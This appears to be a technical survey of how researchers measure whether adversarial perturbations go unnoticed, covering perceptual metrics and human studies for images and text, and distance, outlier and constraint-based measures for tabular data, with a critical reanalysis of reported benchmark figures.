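Attack papers still have to combine thousands of pixel differences into one number. *Evaluating Adversarial Protections for Diffusion Personalization* (2025) uses their L2 norm, which has the old problem that very different changes can get the same score. In an image of 100 by 100 pixels, a difference of 0.5 at every pixel gives √(10,000 × 0.25) = 50, and a difference of 10 at just 25 pixels gives √(25 × 100) = 50. The first could be a tint too faint to see, and the second a small, glaring spot. CIEDE2000 also ignores where the colours are, so a shifted photograph scores as badly as it does under L2.

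Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS), from Zhang and colleagues in 2018, uses a neural network that someone has already trained on images:

1. Run both images through the network and record its internal activations at several layers.
2. At each position in each layer, scale the list of activations to length 1.
3. Subtract one image's activations from the other's and multiply the differences by a set of weights.
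4. Square the results, average them over positions and add up the layers.

The weights in LPIPS come from people's judgements of which of two distorted pictures looks more like a reference picture. A score of 0 means no difference. The network's early layers respond to edges and textures and its later ones to larger shapes, so LPIPS can pick up patterns that a pixel-by-pixel measure misses. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks on vision systems, says LPIPS matches human perception better than traditional metrics.

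However, LPIPS depends on the kind of model that adversarial examples exploit. Goodfellow and colleagues called adversarial examples disappointing because researchers had been using distances between network activations to approximate how different images look to people. An attacker with the LPIPS network can use its gradients to search for a visible change that gets a low score, just as PGD searches for a wrong label. A designer who includes LPIPS in an attack's loss and then evaluates the attack with LPIPS also rewards visible changes that LPIPS scores too low, even if unintentionally.

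The three measures also disagree in practice. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) compares two versions of an attack that both have SSIM near 0.96, but LPIPS of about 0.24 and 0.38. It also notes that JPEG compression got low LPIPS scores despite obvious artefacts. *Anti-I2V* (2026) presents a method that alters photos to stop others from turning them into fake videos. The method changes colours in Lab space, which the paper argues people notice less, although it lowers SSIM. Of the six methods compared, it had the worst SSIM (0.80) and the third-best LPIPS (0.200). Its designers have an obvious interest in preferring LPIPS, and the scores alone don't show which measure is right.

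A score is easier to interpret next to the score of a familiar edit. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports an average LPIPS of 0.067 for its 8/255 attack, against 0.006 for resaving the image as a high-quality JPEG and 0.074 for cropping two pixels and resizing. It calls the change small but doesn't claim it is invisible. *RAID* (2025), a set of adversarial images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, reports an average SSIM of 0.85 at 8/255, 0.63 at 16/255 and 0.47 at 32/255. It warns that even a low distance doesn't show that people would miss the change.

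### Asking people to spot the change

Researchers can test what people notice directly by showing them altered images, but the results depend greatly on how they ask. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) had 330 people judge photographs of birds. Each person saw ten photos in five versions, one unaltered and the others attacked at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. People did poorly at the two smallest budgets but spotted most of the altered images at 4/255 and over 80% at 8/255. The 8/255 budget is standard on CIFAR-10 leaderboards, but these photos were larger than CIFAR-10 images, and participants had seen examples of what to look for.

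Other studies found much lower rates. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), volunteers looking at faces did no better than chance at 4/255. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) reports that people flagged 27.4% of its altered images at a budget of 8/255 and 42% at 16/255. In both cases, the attack's designers ran the test. Interpreting a flagging rate also requires the false-alarm rate, which is how often people flag clean images. If people flag 27% of altered images, they are guessing if they also flag 27% of clean ones, but many of the changes are visible if they flag only 2% of clean ones.

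*Pushing the Frontier* also compared four attacks at the same L∞ budget of 16. Ten participants each saw 40 images and had to pick the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the remaining two, so the budget is a poor guide to visibility. The researchers had told participants that half the images were altered, when all of them were. Because participants had to pick half the images, the four rates had to average 50%. They therefore rank the attacks but don't measure how often people would notice them in ordinary use.

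Patch attacks, which confine the change to one small area, vary even more in how noticeable they are. In *IAP* (2025), 28 people with a machine learning background viewed pairs of clean and attacked images. They identified 4.2% of the images from the paper's own attack and 94.5% of those from a rival attack.

### SCOOTER

*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) is a more careful study. It tests unrestricted attacks, which recolour or redraw a picture with no norm limit on the pixel changes. The results are supposed to look natural, but without a norm, only people can judge whether they do.

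The 346 participants had first passed a colour-vision test and picked out the edited image in at least five of six pairs. In one of the six experiments, the researchers also tried a looser rule, but they left the extra people it admitted out of the main results. Each participant then rated 50 real photographs and 50 images altered by a single attack, one at a time and without seeing the originals for comparison, from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Six more images served as attention checks. All the attacks targeted the same image classifier, which was trained to resist small L∞ changes.

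Fazlija and colleagues used an equivalence test because a study that finds no significant difference between real and altered images may be too small to detect one. An attack passes the test only if the data show that the average ratings of real and altered images lie within 0.2 points of each other. All six attacks failed, which doesn't prove that people can see the changes, but the smallest gap was more than five times the margin.

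| Attack | How it alters the image | Success rate | Rating, altered | Rating, real | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | diffusion model | 8% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | diffusion model | 43% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |
| SemAdv | shifts hue and saturation | 14% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| DiffAttack | diffusion model | 45% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| cAdv | recolours regions | 31% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
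| NCF | recolours regions | 92% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |

AdvPP looks best, but people rated only its successes, which came from 8% of the photographs. Those photographs may have needed the least change, the same selection effect that distorts average perturbation sizes. The robust classifier may also have made every attack edit images more heavily than it would need to against an ordinary model. Participants knew that some images were fake, unlike someone scrolling past a picture online. The ratings of real photographs are a useful baseline because they fell when convincing fakes were mixed in. Without that baseline, ACA would appear slightly worse than SemAdv.

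Fazlija and colleagues then compared people's ratings with automatic metrics. They ranked the attacks on eight measures of image quality and added up the ranks. NCF, which people found the most obvious, came first by a wide margin, while ACA came last. They also took 15 metrics that compare an altered image with its original, including SSIM and LPIPS, and calculated how closely each metric's ranking of individual images correlated with people's, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. The most consistent metric, a learned quality score called TOPIQ, had a correlation of 0.46 for SemAdv but only 0.27 for DiffAttack and 0.10 for AdvPP, and was slightly negative for cAdv. SSIM had the lowest correlation of the 15 for SemAdv, at 0.07.

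Part of this disagreement may come from the question participants were asked. The metrics measured distance from the original, which participants never saw. A red car repainted blue is far from the original photo but can still look real. *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) asked people about similarity to the original and got a different order, with DiffAttack at 0.76, ACA at 0.28 and NCF at 0.19. Fazlija and colleagues describe ACA's output as entirely new images that only vaguely resemble the input, which would explain why it does better when participants can't compare it with the original. If a paper reports a "user study" without giving the question, readers can't tell whether it measured realism or similarity.

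GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was also tested as a replacement for human raters. It rated about 90% of the altered images from four attacks negatively, but only 61% of those from ACA and 29% of those from AdvPP. Rating one attack's images this way cost at most about $5, compared with £215 for a full study with people. The model was a cheap way to reject obvious failures, but it missed most of AdvPP's edits, which people also found hardest to spot.

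### Counting words and reading sentences

A word can't be changed by an amount too small to see, so researchers count the share of words changed, which is L0 divided by the length of the text. This share doesn't measure how much the meaning changes. Changing "a gripping film" to "a gripping movie" alters one word in three, and so does changing it to "a boring film". Only the second change reverses the verdict of a film review, so a model's answer should change in response.

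Other automatic measures cover grammar and fluency. A grammar checker counts how many errors the attack has added. Perplexity measures how surprising a language model finds the text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ log p(wordᵢ | earlier words)),

where N is the number of words. Higher values mean less predictable text. In the results for long film reviews in *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (2019), one search method changed 7.0% of the words and increased grammar errors by 8.1%, while another changed 7.8% and increased errors by 5.2%. Their perplexities were almost the same. The method that changed fewer words therefore produced worse grammar, and neither measure would catch "a boring film".

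Sentence similarity is meant to measure how close two sentences are in meaning. A neural network called an encoder turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. A score of 1 means that they point the same way. But opposites such as "gripping" and "boring" appear in much the same contexts, so an encoder can give a high score to two reviews that differ only in that word. Sentence similarity is also a learned measure, like LPIPS, so an attack can search for sentences that score well but read badly.

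The threshold for similarity matters as much as the way it is measured. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, examined two attacks that swap words for synonyms and found that 38% of the changes introduced grammatical errors. They then asked people how similar the words and sentences had to be to preserve the meaning. When they tightened the attacks' limits to match, the success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points, because most of the original successes had depended on a lenient definition of "similar".

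Studies with people usually ask for a label and a naturalness rating. In the 2019 study, three workers labelled each review as positive or negative and rated it from 1 (machine-generated) to 3 (human-written). The majority decided the label. *Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization* (2021) used five film fans to rate 400 altered reviews on a scale from 1 to 5. Its own attack scored between "not sure" and "more like human-written". The two papers' scores aren't comparable because the scales differ. Neither set is much use without ratings of ordinary reviews, because people can mistake those for machine writing too.

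*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) sets two separate requirements for adversarial text. The text should keep its meaning for readers, which the paper calls validity (for tables, the word means obeying the data's rules), and it should look natural, as though a person wrote it. Of the earlier attack papers it reviewed, three used no human judges and only 12 considered naturalness, each in a limited setting. Its own survey found that attacks can change how people understand a text, and an attack that does this has failed even if it also changes the model's answer.

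### Judging the original at a glance

These studies work because people can tell what the original shows. All 40 of Tramèr and colleagues' raters gave the same label to 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, so when most of them labelled an altered digit differently, the alteration was probably the cause. Fazlija and colleagues kept only photographs with one recognisable object, partly to avoid disputes over the correct label. Most readers can also tell whether a film review is favourable. Loan data is different, because nobody can tell from a row in a table whether the applicant will repay, or that an income of 4,200 used to be 4,000.

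## Distance and number of changed features in tables

A person looking at a table cannot see that an income of 4,200 used to be 4,000, so most studies of attacks on tables measure the change with norms from image research. Pixels share one scale, but a loan table mixes euros, ratios, years and job types. The L2 distance between two rows adds the squared difference in euros to the squared difference in a ratio, so the result depends largely on the choice of units.

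### Versions A and B on a common scale

Both versions of the loan application raise the monthly income from 4,000 to 4,200. Version A leaves the debt-to-income ratio at 0.40, which contradicts the rest of the row, while version B lowers it to the correct 0.381.

The usual remedy for mixed units is min-max scaling, which subtracts a column's minimum and divides by its range, so that every column runs from 0 to 1. If incomes run from 0 to 20,000 and ratios from 0 to 1, the income changes by 0.010 and the ratio by 0.01905. Then

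L2(A) = 0.010 and L2(B) = √(0.010² + 0.01905²) ≈ 0.022.

In raw units the two distances were practically equal. After scaling, the self-contradictory row is less than half as far from the original as the consistent one, and it still changes one column instead of two. Other scales give other answers:

| Scaling | L2 of A | L2 of B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 200 |
| By range, incomes up to 20,000 | 0.010 | 0.022 |
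| By range, incomes up to 1,000,000 | 0.0002 | 0.019 |
| By standard deviation (2,000 for income, 0.15 for the ratio) | 0.10 | 0.16 |

No rescaling can make B's distance smaller than A's, because B makes the same change to income as A plus one other change. But the size of the gap depends on the scale. A single applicant with an income of 1,000,000 would widen the income range so much that B's distance would be 95 times A's. It would also raise the largest income change allowed by a budget of ε = 0.3 from 6,000 to 300,000.

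Categories make the problem worse. Switching the applicant from "employed" to "self-employed" changes two one-hot columns by 1 each, for an L2 distance of √2, or about 1.41. That is 141 times the distance of version A, and more than moving the income from one end of its range to the other. An attack that minimises L2 will therefore tend not to change categories if a numerical change can succeed. The switch has an L∞ distance of 1, so any smaller perturbation budget rules it out. With label encoding scaled to 0–1, the same switch has a distance of 0.5, and a switch from "employed" to "unemployed" has a distance of 1.

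Gower's distance, a 1971 measure for mixed data, scores each numerical feature by its change divided by its range and each categorical feature as 0 if unchanged or 1 if changed, then averages the scores. With four features (income, debt payments, ratio and employment), A scores 0.0025, B scores 0.0073 and the switch of employment scores 0.25. The switch no longer counts twice, but it still counts as much as moving a number across its whole range. He et al. suggest Gower's distance as an alternative to the norms. They also list six earlier papers on tabular attacks that dropped the categories, label-encoded them, one-hot encoded them or cut the numbers into bins, so distances from different papers may not be comparable.

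### Seven properties of an unnoticed change

*Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2024) proposed seven properties for judging whether a change to a row would go unnoticed.

| Property | What it requires of the altered row | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Proximity | It lies close to the original | L1, L2 or L∞ |
| Sparsity | Few features differ from the original | L0 |
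| Deviation | It resembles the rest of the data | Mahalanobis distance |
| Sensitivity | Features that normally vary little have moved little | Change divided by standard deviation |
| Immutability | Fixed features, such as date of birth, are the same | Inspection |
| Feasibility | Every value is realistic, so nobody is 200 years old | Inspection |
| Feature interdependency | Related features, such as age and age group, agree | Inspection |

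The last three depend on knowledge of the subject, so He and colleagues judged them by looking through examples. Written rules can automate part of that work. The first four have formulas. Write x′ for the altered version of row x, σⱼ for the standard deviation of feature j and V for the covariance matrix, which records how much each column varies and how the columns vary together. Then

proximity = ‖x′ − x‖, usually L2,

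sparsity = the number of features with x′ⱼ ≠ xⱼ,

deviation = √[(x′ − x)ᵀ V⁻¹ (x′ − x)],

sensitivity = Σ |x′ⱼ − xⱼ| / σⱼ, summed over the numerical features.

Sensitivity is based on an idea from images, where a speckle stands out more in a smooth area. A column whose values hardly vary is like a smooth area, and dividing by its small standard deviation makes a change there count for more. With the standard deviations from the table above, A's sensitivity is 0.10 and B's is 0.10 + 0.127 = 0.227. The impossible row therefore scores better than the possible one on proximity, sparsity and sensitivity.

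Deviation can give the opposite answer, because it takes account of how features move together. Let u and v be the changes to income and ratio in standard deviations, and r the correlation between the two columns. For two features the formula becomes

deviation² = (u² − 2ruv + v²) / (1 − r²).

Version A has u = 0.1 and v = 0, and version B has u = 0.1 and v = −0.127. In a table where people with higher incomes have much lower ratios (r = −0.8), A's deviation is 0.167 and B's is 0.127. B's is smaller because B moves both features in the direction they usually move together in the data. If the correlation is only −0.5, A has the smaller deviation, at 0.115 against 0.134 for B. The two deviations are equal at a correlation of about −0.64. Deviation therefore accounts for the general correlation between the columns but not for the exact division that relates them.

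### The chi-squared cutoff

A distance of 0.167 doesn't show whether the row would stand out. In their later benchmark, He and colleagues convert the distance into a yes-or-no test by measuring from the mean μ of the data and calling a row an outlier when

(x′ − μ)ᵀ V⁻¹ (x′ − μ) > χ²(α, d).

The right-hand side is the cutoff, the value that a chi-squared variable with d degrees of freedom exceeds with probability α, where d is the number of columns. At α = 0.05, the cutoff is 5.99 for two columns and about 130 for 105 columns. The outlier rate is the share of altered rows above the cutoff.

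This test is far too coarse to detect version A. If the applicant was originally exactly average, A's distance from the mean is 0.167, while the cutoff on the same scale is √5.99, or 2.45. So a row can break the table's arithmetic and still be near the middle of the data.

The cutoff also assumes roughly normal data. For normal data, the squared distances follow the chi-squared distribution, so the test flags a share α of ordinary rows. Income is usually skewed, many financial columns are zero for most people, and a one-hot column contains only zeros and ones. On data like these, α no longer gives the false-alarm rate.

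One-hot columns cause a second problem because the columns for one categorical feature always add up to 1. Their sum has no variance, so V is singular, meaning it has no inverse, and the formula can't be applied as written. An analyst can drop one column per categorical feature, use a pseudo-inverse, which ignores directions without variance, or add a small constant to V's diagonal.

The method of inverting V can determine the result. Suppose an attack turns (1, 0, 0) into (0.9, 0.1, 0.1), so the columns add up to 1.1 instead of 1. This impossible total adds nothing to the squared distance under the pseudo-inverse, but it adds more than 3,000 with a constant of 0.000001 on the diagonal, far above any of the cutoffs here. An outlier rate on one-hot data is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the analyst inverted V.

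For both reasons, an outlier rate should be reported alongside the rate for unaltered rows. If the test flags 16% of ordinary applicants, an attack with an outlier rate of 20% has made its rows only slightly more unusual.

### What the 2024 study found

He et al. ran five attacks on three models: logistic regression, a linear support vector classifier and a small neural network. The first two separate the classes with a flat boundary. The five datasets cover census incomes (Adult), German credit applications, criminal re-offending (COMPAS), diabetes and breast cancer. They left out decision trees because the attacks need gradients. The L∞ attacks were limited to a perturbation size of 0.3.

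The attacks differed little in how many features they changed. On the 30-feature breast cancer data, every attack changed between 29.7 and 30 features on average. On the three datasets with categorical features, the attacks changed mostly the numerical ones. C&W usually had the smallest L2 distance on logistic regression and the neural network. On the support vector classifier, the researchers excluded C&W because it succeeded too rarely, and DeepFool had the smallest distance among the remaining attacks.

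The deviation figures are too small for the Mahalanobis formula. A Mahalanobis distance can't be less than the L2 distance divided by the square root of the data's total variance. The diabetes data have eight columns, and a column scaled to 0–1 has a variance of at most 0.25, so the total is at most 2. FGSM's average L2 distance of 0.78 against logistic regression therefore implies a deviation of at least 0.55, but the study reports 0.14. Scaling the columns to unit variance would lower the minimum only to 0.28. The calculation may have multiplied by V instead of V⁻¹, which would give a higher deviation to common kinds of change than to rare ones. Unless the gap is explained, the study's ranking of attacks by deviation is weak evidence.

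FGSM's success rate against logistic regression was 85.0% on Adult and 79.3% on COMPAS, almost exactly the model's accuracy on each (85.3% and 79.6%). This happens when an attack flips nearly every prediction of a two-class model, right or wrong, so FGSM's success rate on correctly classified rows was probably close to 100%. C&W's success rate against the support vector classifier on Adult was 14.8%, but the classifier's ordinary error rate was 14.7%, so the attack probably achieved nothing there. He et al. excluded this result from their comparison of imperceptibility because they required a success rate of at least 30%.

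They conclude that attacks trade off success against imperceptibility, partly because successful examples from DeepFool, C&W and LowProFool had moved further than unsuccessful ones. But many of the "unsuccessful" examples may be rows that the model had misclassified and the attack corrected. These rows often lie near the decision boundary and need only a small change to cross it, which could produce the same pattern without any trade-off.

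### Fixed features, unrealistic values and broken relations

The inspected examples show failures that the four formulas do not measure. Against the neural network on Adult, DeepFool changed a person's race in 10% of its 6,513 examples, sex in 5% and marital status in 17%. The researchers treated all three as fixed, although marital status can change.

FGSM, PGD and C&W never changed these categorical features. For FGSM and PGD, the perturbation budget is enough to explain why. If an attack can move each column of (1, 0, 0) by at most 0.3, the first column stays at 0.7 or more and the others at 0.3 or less, so converting the vector back to the nearest category gives the original one. He et al. therefore don't credit these attacks with respecting fixed features.

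In one COMPAS example, DeepFool changed a man's age from 80 to 18, his prior offences from 0 to 38 and his race from "Caucasian" to "Native American", but left his age group at "Greater than 45". In another, it changed an age from 83 to 18 and the age group to "Less than 25". Nothing in DeepFool links the two columns, and the researchers attributed the match to coincidence.

To judge feasibility, they compared altered diabetes records with medical reference ranges. This is one patient whom logistic regression first classified as not diabetic and then, after each attack, as diabetic:

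| | Glucose | Insulin | Body mass index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86 | 71 | 30.2 |
| C&W | 136 | 69 | 43.2 |
| DeepFool | 160 | 51 | 49.0 |
| LowProFool | 199 | 31 | 67.1 |

The reference ranges mostly separate healthy values from unhealthy ones, not possible values from impossible ones. A body mass index of 67 is extreme, but such patients exist. The larger problem is that the correct diagnosis may have changed. The reference table puts the threshold for diabetes at a glucose level of 200, so classifying a patient with a level of 199 and severe obesity as diabetic is not an obvious mistake.

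### LowProFool's weighted norm

The attack with the most extreme values in that table was designed to be inconspicuous. LowProFool comes from the 2019 paper *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*. It assumes that an expert checks the important columns of a row and skims the rest, so it makes changes to important columns more expensive. As He and colleagues write it, the attack solves

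minimise ‖δ ⊙ v‖² subject to f(x + δ) ≠ f(x),

where ⊙ multiplies the two lists feature by feature and v holds the importance of each feature. The importance is the absolute value of the feature's correlation with the label. Suppose income has a correlation of 0.40 with repayment and years at the current address has 0.05. Moving the address column by 0.20 then costs 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01, the same as moving income by 0.025. In practice, the attack adds this cost to a penalty for failing to change the prediction and minimises the total.

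The weights are another rescaling of the columns, so the distance for version A is still no larger than for version B. A feature with no correlation to the label can take any value, however absurd, without adding to the distance. Correlation with the label is also only a guess at which features a clerk looks at. LowProFool doesn't handle categorical features either, so He and colleagues tested it only on the diabetes and breast cancer data.

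Against logistic regression on the diabetes data, LowProFool's average L2 distance was 0.75, compared with 0.27 for DeepFool and 0.19 for C&W, at similar success rates. A larger L2 distance is expected because LowProFool minimises a different distance. But in the example above, it also raised glucose and body mass index, the two features that mattered most to the model, further than the other attacks did. Its weights were meant to discourage large changes to such features, yet it had probably pushed both to the top of their range, since a second patient ended up with the same two values, 199 and 67.1.

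### TabAttackBench

He et al. extended this work in TabAttackBench, whose journal version appeared in 2026. It covers five attacks (FGSM, BIM, PGD, DeepFool and C&W), with random noise as a baseline, and eleven datasets of 569 to a million rows. Eight of the datasets contain only numbers, and three also contain categories. The four models are logistic regression, a plain neural network, and TabTransformer and FT-Transformer, which use attention to relate the features in a row. TabAttackBench one-hot encodes categories, scales numbers to 0–1 and tests perturbation budgets from 0.01 to 1. For the L∞ attacks, success most often levelled off at a budget of 0.3, nearly a third of a column's range.

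On most datasets, the L∞ attacks succeeded more often, while DeepFool and C&W stayed closer to the originals. Plotting success against the perturbation budget can reveal problems with an attack's settings. On one dataset, BIM's success rate on FT-Transformer fell from 100% to about 40% as the budget grew, but the drop disappeared when the researchers shortened BIM's steps and doubled their number.

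The benchmark's main text reports a large gap in deviation between attacks. On Adult, which has 6 numerical and 99 one-hot columns, outlier rates are near 100% for the L∞ attacks, 14–34% for C&W and 20–46% for DeepFool.

Most of the attacks also left categories almost unchanged. On the neural networks, FGSM and BIM changed nearly all the numerical columns but at most 1% of the category columns, and DeepFool changed at most 0.4%. He et al. attribute this to the larger perturbation needed, since changing a category means changing two columns. That makes sense for DeepFool, which minimises L2. But FGSM changes every column that has a gradient, whatever the total distance, so the columns it didn't change probably had no gradient. This could happen if the networks look categories up in a table instead of calculating with the zeros and ones that encode them.

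PGD was the exception, changing about half the category columns. He and colleagues attribute this to its projection step, which they consider well suited to one-hot data. PGD's random start is a simpler explanation. It shifts every column up or down at random, and clipping to the 0–1 range then resets the zeros that moved down, so about half of the zeros end up changed. Random noise, which has no projection aimed at categories, also changed 52% of Adult's columns. At a budget of 0.3, PGD's changes couldn't have switched a category.

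The sensitivity scores have a related problem. The calculation seems to divide by the number of changed columns, so an attack could improve its score by also altering columns that sensitivity doesn't measure. FGSM at a budget of 0.3 moves each numerical column by 0.3, except where it hits the end of the range, so its sensitivity should be about the same on every model. But on Adult the benchmark reports 0.13 for logistic regression and 1.04 for the plain neural network. FGSM changed about 45 columns on logistic regression and 5 on the network, which conflicts with He and colleagues' suggestion that linear boundaries limit changes to narrow features. Multiplying each score by its number of changed columns gives nearly equal values, 6.0 and 5.4.

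### An attack that did nothing

C&W has the smallest distances in the benchmark, and some of them are zero. On jm1, a dataset about software defects, its average L2 distance against logistic regression is 0.0000, and the share of changed features is 0% in the main text. An attack that changes nothing can't cause a misclassification, but C&W's success rate there is 19.25%. The model's accuracy on unaltered rows is 80.75%, so the "successes" are exactly the rows it already misclassified. The random-noise baseline has the same success rate.

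The benchmark allows this because it counts any wrong answer as a success and divides by the total number of test rows. Its average distances also include rows where the attack failed, so a weak attack that leaves rows unchanged can look precise.

However, the appendix lists 99.93% of features as changed in the same jm1 experiment. Both figures could be right if only one calculation ignored tiny differences. C&W converts each value to another scale and back, and rounding errors could change nearly every column by a tiny amount. A count of changed features therefore needs to treat two values as equal when they differ by less than a set tolerance, such as one euro for income.

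On Adult, C&W's average distance against the plain neural network is also 0.0000, yet 16% of the rows are outliers. Since the attack barely changed them, the outlier test must flag about 16% of ordinary Adult rows, several times the 5% expected from normal data at α = 0.05. The benchmark also can't have used its formula that measures distance from the original row, because an unchanged row would then have a distance of zero and could never be an outlier.

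C&W's low outlier rates on Adult are mostly the rates of unaltered data. Its success rate against logistic regression was 20%, but the model already misclassified 17% of rows without an attack. On the Electricity dataset, by contrast, C&W succeeded on at least 98% of rows with an average distance of at most 0.17, so its distances there are those of working adversarial examples.

### A distance larger than the budget allows

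An L∞ budget also limits L2. If none of d columns can change by more than ε, then

L2 = √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²) ≤ √(d · ε²) = ε√d.

For Adult's 105 columns at a budget of 0.3, the maximum distance is 0.3 × √105 ≈ 3.07. He and colleagues say they also used 0.3 for this comparison in the earlier version of the benchmark, but that version reports an average distance of 4.42 for PGD against the plain neural network, which is impossible at that budget.

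The journal version repeats the 4.42 but assigns it to logistic regression. But its appendix gives PGD's distances at a budget of 0.3 as 1.95 for logistic regression and 1.33 to 1.36 for the three networks, all well under the limit. The appendix also lists the most successful budget for each model, which for PGD on Adult was 1 for the plain network and 0.5 for FT-Transformer. Scaling the appendix distances in proportion to these budgets gives 4.44 and 2.27, very close to the 4.42 and 2.25 in the main text. So the main text seems to report distances at each model's best budget instead of the common one, and the 4.42 probably belongs to the plain network, as in the earlier version.

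This affects more than one number, because the main text compares attacks and models as though they all had the same budget. The appendix allows a fairer comparison. These are its outlier rates on Adult, with a budget of 0.3 for FGSM, BIM and PGD:

| Attack | Logistic regression | Plain network | TabTransformer | FT-Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 100% | 73% | 100% | 97% |
| BIM | 100% | 73% | 100% | 98% |
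| PGD | 100% | 39% | 100% | 94% |
| DeepFool | 52% | 57% | 46% | 20% |
| C&W | 16% | 16% | 16% | 14% |
| Random noise | 20% | 23% | 23% | 20% |

The L∞ attacks still produce more outliers on three of the four models, but on the plain network DeepFool produces more than PGD. DeepFool's outlier rates reach 57% here but only 46% in the main text, although its distances agree between the two, so the budget can't explain every discrepancy. PGD's average distance is almost the same on the plain network (1.33) as on TabTransformer (1.35), but its outlier rate is 39% on the plain network and 100% on TabTransformer. On FT-Transformer, DeepFool succeeded on 98% of rows with an outlier rate of 20%, only four points above the apparent rate for unaltered data.

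## Rules that a changed row must obey

Version A of the loan application would probably pass an outlier test, but a written rule catches its false debt-to-income ratio. Of the 53 studies in the 2025 review by Dyrmishi and colleagues, 44 tried in some way to keep altered rows possible. Only 28 dealt with relations between columns, and 13 covered fixed features, allowed values and relations together.

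### Kinds of rule

*Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) sorts rules into four types: features the attacker cannot change, lower and upper limits, data types, and relations between features. The table below divides them more finely. A subscript 0 marks a value in the original row.

| Kind of rule | Example | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Range | An age lies between 0 and 120 | 0 ≤ age ≤ 120 |
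| Type | The number of open accounts is whole | open = 0, 1, 2, … |
| Listed values | A loan runs for 36 or 60 months | term = 36 or term = 60 |
| One active category | An applicant has one employment status | e₁ + e₂ + e₃ = 1, each 0 or 1 |
| Fixed feature | The date of birth stays the same | birth = birth₀ |
| One direction only | A botnet cannot reduce its number of connections | connections ≥ connections₀ |
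| Order | Open accounts never exceed total accounts | open ≤ total |
| If-then | A web address containing "http" also contains a slash | http = 0 or slashes > 0 |
| Exact ratio | Debt-to-income ratio | ratio = debt / income |
| Exact total | Total debt | total = mortgage + credit card |

Most of these rules describe the data, so anyone who has the altered row can check them. Rules about which features are fixed and in which direction others may change describe what the attacker can do, and checking them also requires the original row. A lender sees only the application it receives, so it can't tell whether someone has changed a date of birth. The set of fixed features also depends on who the attacker is. Simonetto and colleagues fix the 19 features in Lending Club loan data that the company controls, since no borrower can edit them.

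### From a rule to a score

An attack that follows gradients needs more than a yes or no. Simonetto and colleagues therefore turn each rule into a penalty, a function that is zero when the row obeys the rule and grows with the size of the violation:

- a = b becomes |a − b|.
- a ≤ b becomes max(0, a − b). For a strict a < b, they add a tiny constant inside the brackets, so that equality also counts as a violation.
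- If two rules must both hold, their penalties add up.
- If only one of two rules must hold, the smaller penalty counts.

A 48-month loan from a lender that offers only 36 and 60 months has a penalty of min(|48 − 36|, |48 − 60|) = 12. For the ratio rule, version A of the loan application has a penalty of

|0.40 − 1,600 / 4,200| = 0.01905,

and version B has a penalty of zero, apart from rounding.

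Dogoulis, Bernier and colleagues (2025), in *Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories*, square the violations and add them up. With c₁ to cₘ as the violations of m rules, the score is

V(x) = c₁(x)² + c₂(x)² + … + cₘ(x)².

Version A scores 0.01905², or about 0.00036. If it also had a 48-month term, its score would be 144.00036, and the false ratio would have almost no effect on the total.

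Even how a rule is written affects the score. If the ratio rule is written in the equivalent form debt = ratio × income, version A's violation is |1,600 − 0.40 × 4,200| = 80 euros and its score is 6,400, nearly 18 million times higher. Dividing each violation by a typical size for its rule would help, but a paper would also have to state the typical size it chose.

Squaring also makes one large violation count more than several small ones with the same sum. A single violation of 0.1 scores 0.01, while ten violations of 0.01 score 0.001 in total. Simonetto and colleagues add their penalties without squaring, which gives 0.1 in both cases.

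### Passing, failing and nearly passing

A filter only checks whether every penalty is zero, and in practice it needs a tolerance. Version B's ratio, rounded to 0.381, differs from the exact value by about 0.00005, so a filter with no tolerance would reject both versions. A tolerance of 0.001 accepts B and rejects A. However, if the lender stored ratios to one decimal place, both rows would contain 0.4, and A would be valid.

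Filtering out invalid rows suits the final count of successes, because a row that narrowly breaks a rule may be as useless to an attacker as one that breaks it by a wide margin. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024), a benchmark for neural networks on tables, describes a monitoring system that quarantines any input that breaks a rule. A graded score is more useful during the search, because it shows which of two invalid rows is closer to being valid.

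Reporting only the average violation can mislead. If 99 rows in 100 obey every rule and the last one scores 184, the average is 1.84. The average is also 1.84 if all 100 rows are invalid and score 1.84 each.

### Success among valid examples

An attack counts as a valid success if the model gives the wrong answer, the row obeys every rule, and the perturbation stays within the budget. The success rate also depends on which rows are in the denominator. Suppose an attack flips 450 of 900 correctly classified rows, but only 90 of the flipped rows are valid. It also produces 110 valid rows that the model still classifies correctly. The valid success rate is then 10% of all 900 rows, or 45% of the 200 valid rows.

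| Figure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate, ignoring the rules | 450 / 900 | 50% |
| Valid successes among all attacked rows | 90 / 900 | 10% |
| Successes among valid rows only | 90 / 200 | 45% |

The 45% leaves out the 700 rows on which the attack produced nothing usable. An attack that made only one valid row and fooled the model with it would score 100%. The 10% figure is better for comparing attacks because it counts invalid rows as failures. Both papers by Simonetto and colleagues do the same, so an invalid row counts as correctly classified in robust accuracy.

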